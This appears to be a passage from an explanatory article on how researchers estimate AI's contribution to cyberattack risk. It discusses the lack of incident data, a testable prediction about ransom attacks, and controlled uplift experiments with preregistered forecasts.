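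Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has yet validated estimates of this kind against what attackers went on to do, because the catastrophes of greatest concern haven't happened and smaller incidents are poorly documented. People who record security flaws, for example, usually don't note whether AI played a part. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but AI systems may change several times before anyone has collected a year of good data.

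Some predictions are specific enough to test sooner. One of the nine risk models implies that each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransom attacks once AI systems can do all the tasks in the harder benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. The lack of an increase would be good evidence against the estimate, but the cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because attacks might also rise for other reasons, such as larger ransoms or less effective policing.

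Controlled experiments avoid much of that problem. Researchers can give some people an AI system, have others work without one, and compare how many complete a harmless version of a task. If experts predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 50% to 60% and the experiment found a rise to 80%, the estimate for that step would need to change, and so would the total. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such experiments begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Experiments can't measure how many criminals will attack or how much a ransom will cost, the quantities on which the human and simulated experts disagreed most. But experiments are likely to become more important, because as AI use spreads among attackers, real incidents will no longer show what attackers could have done without it.
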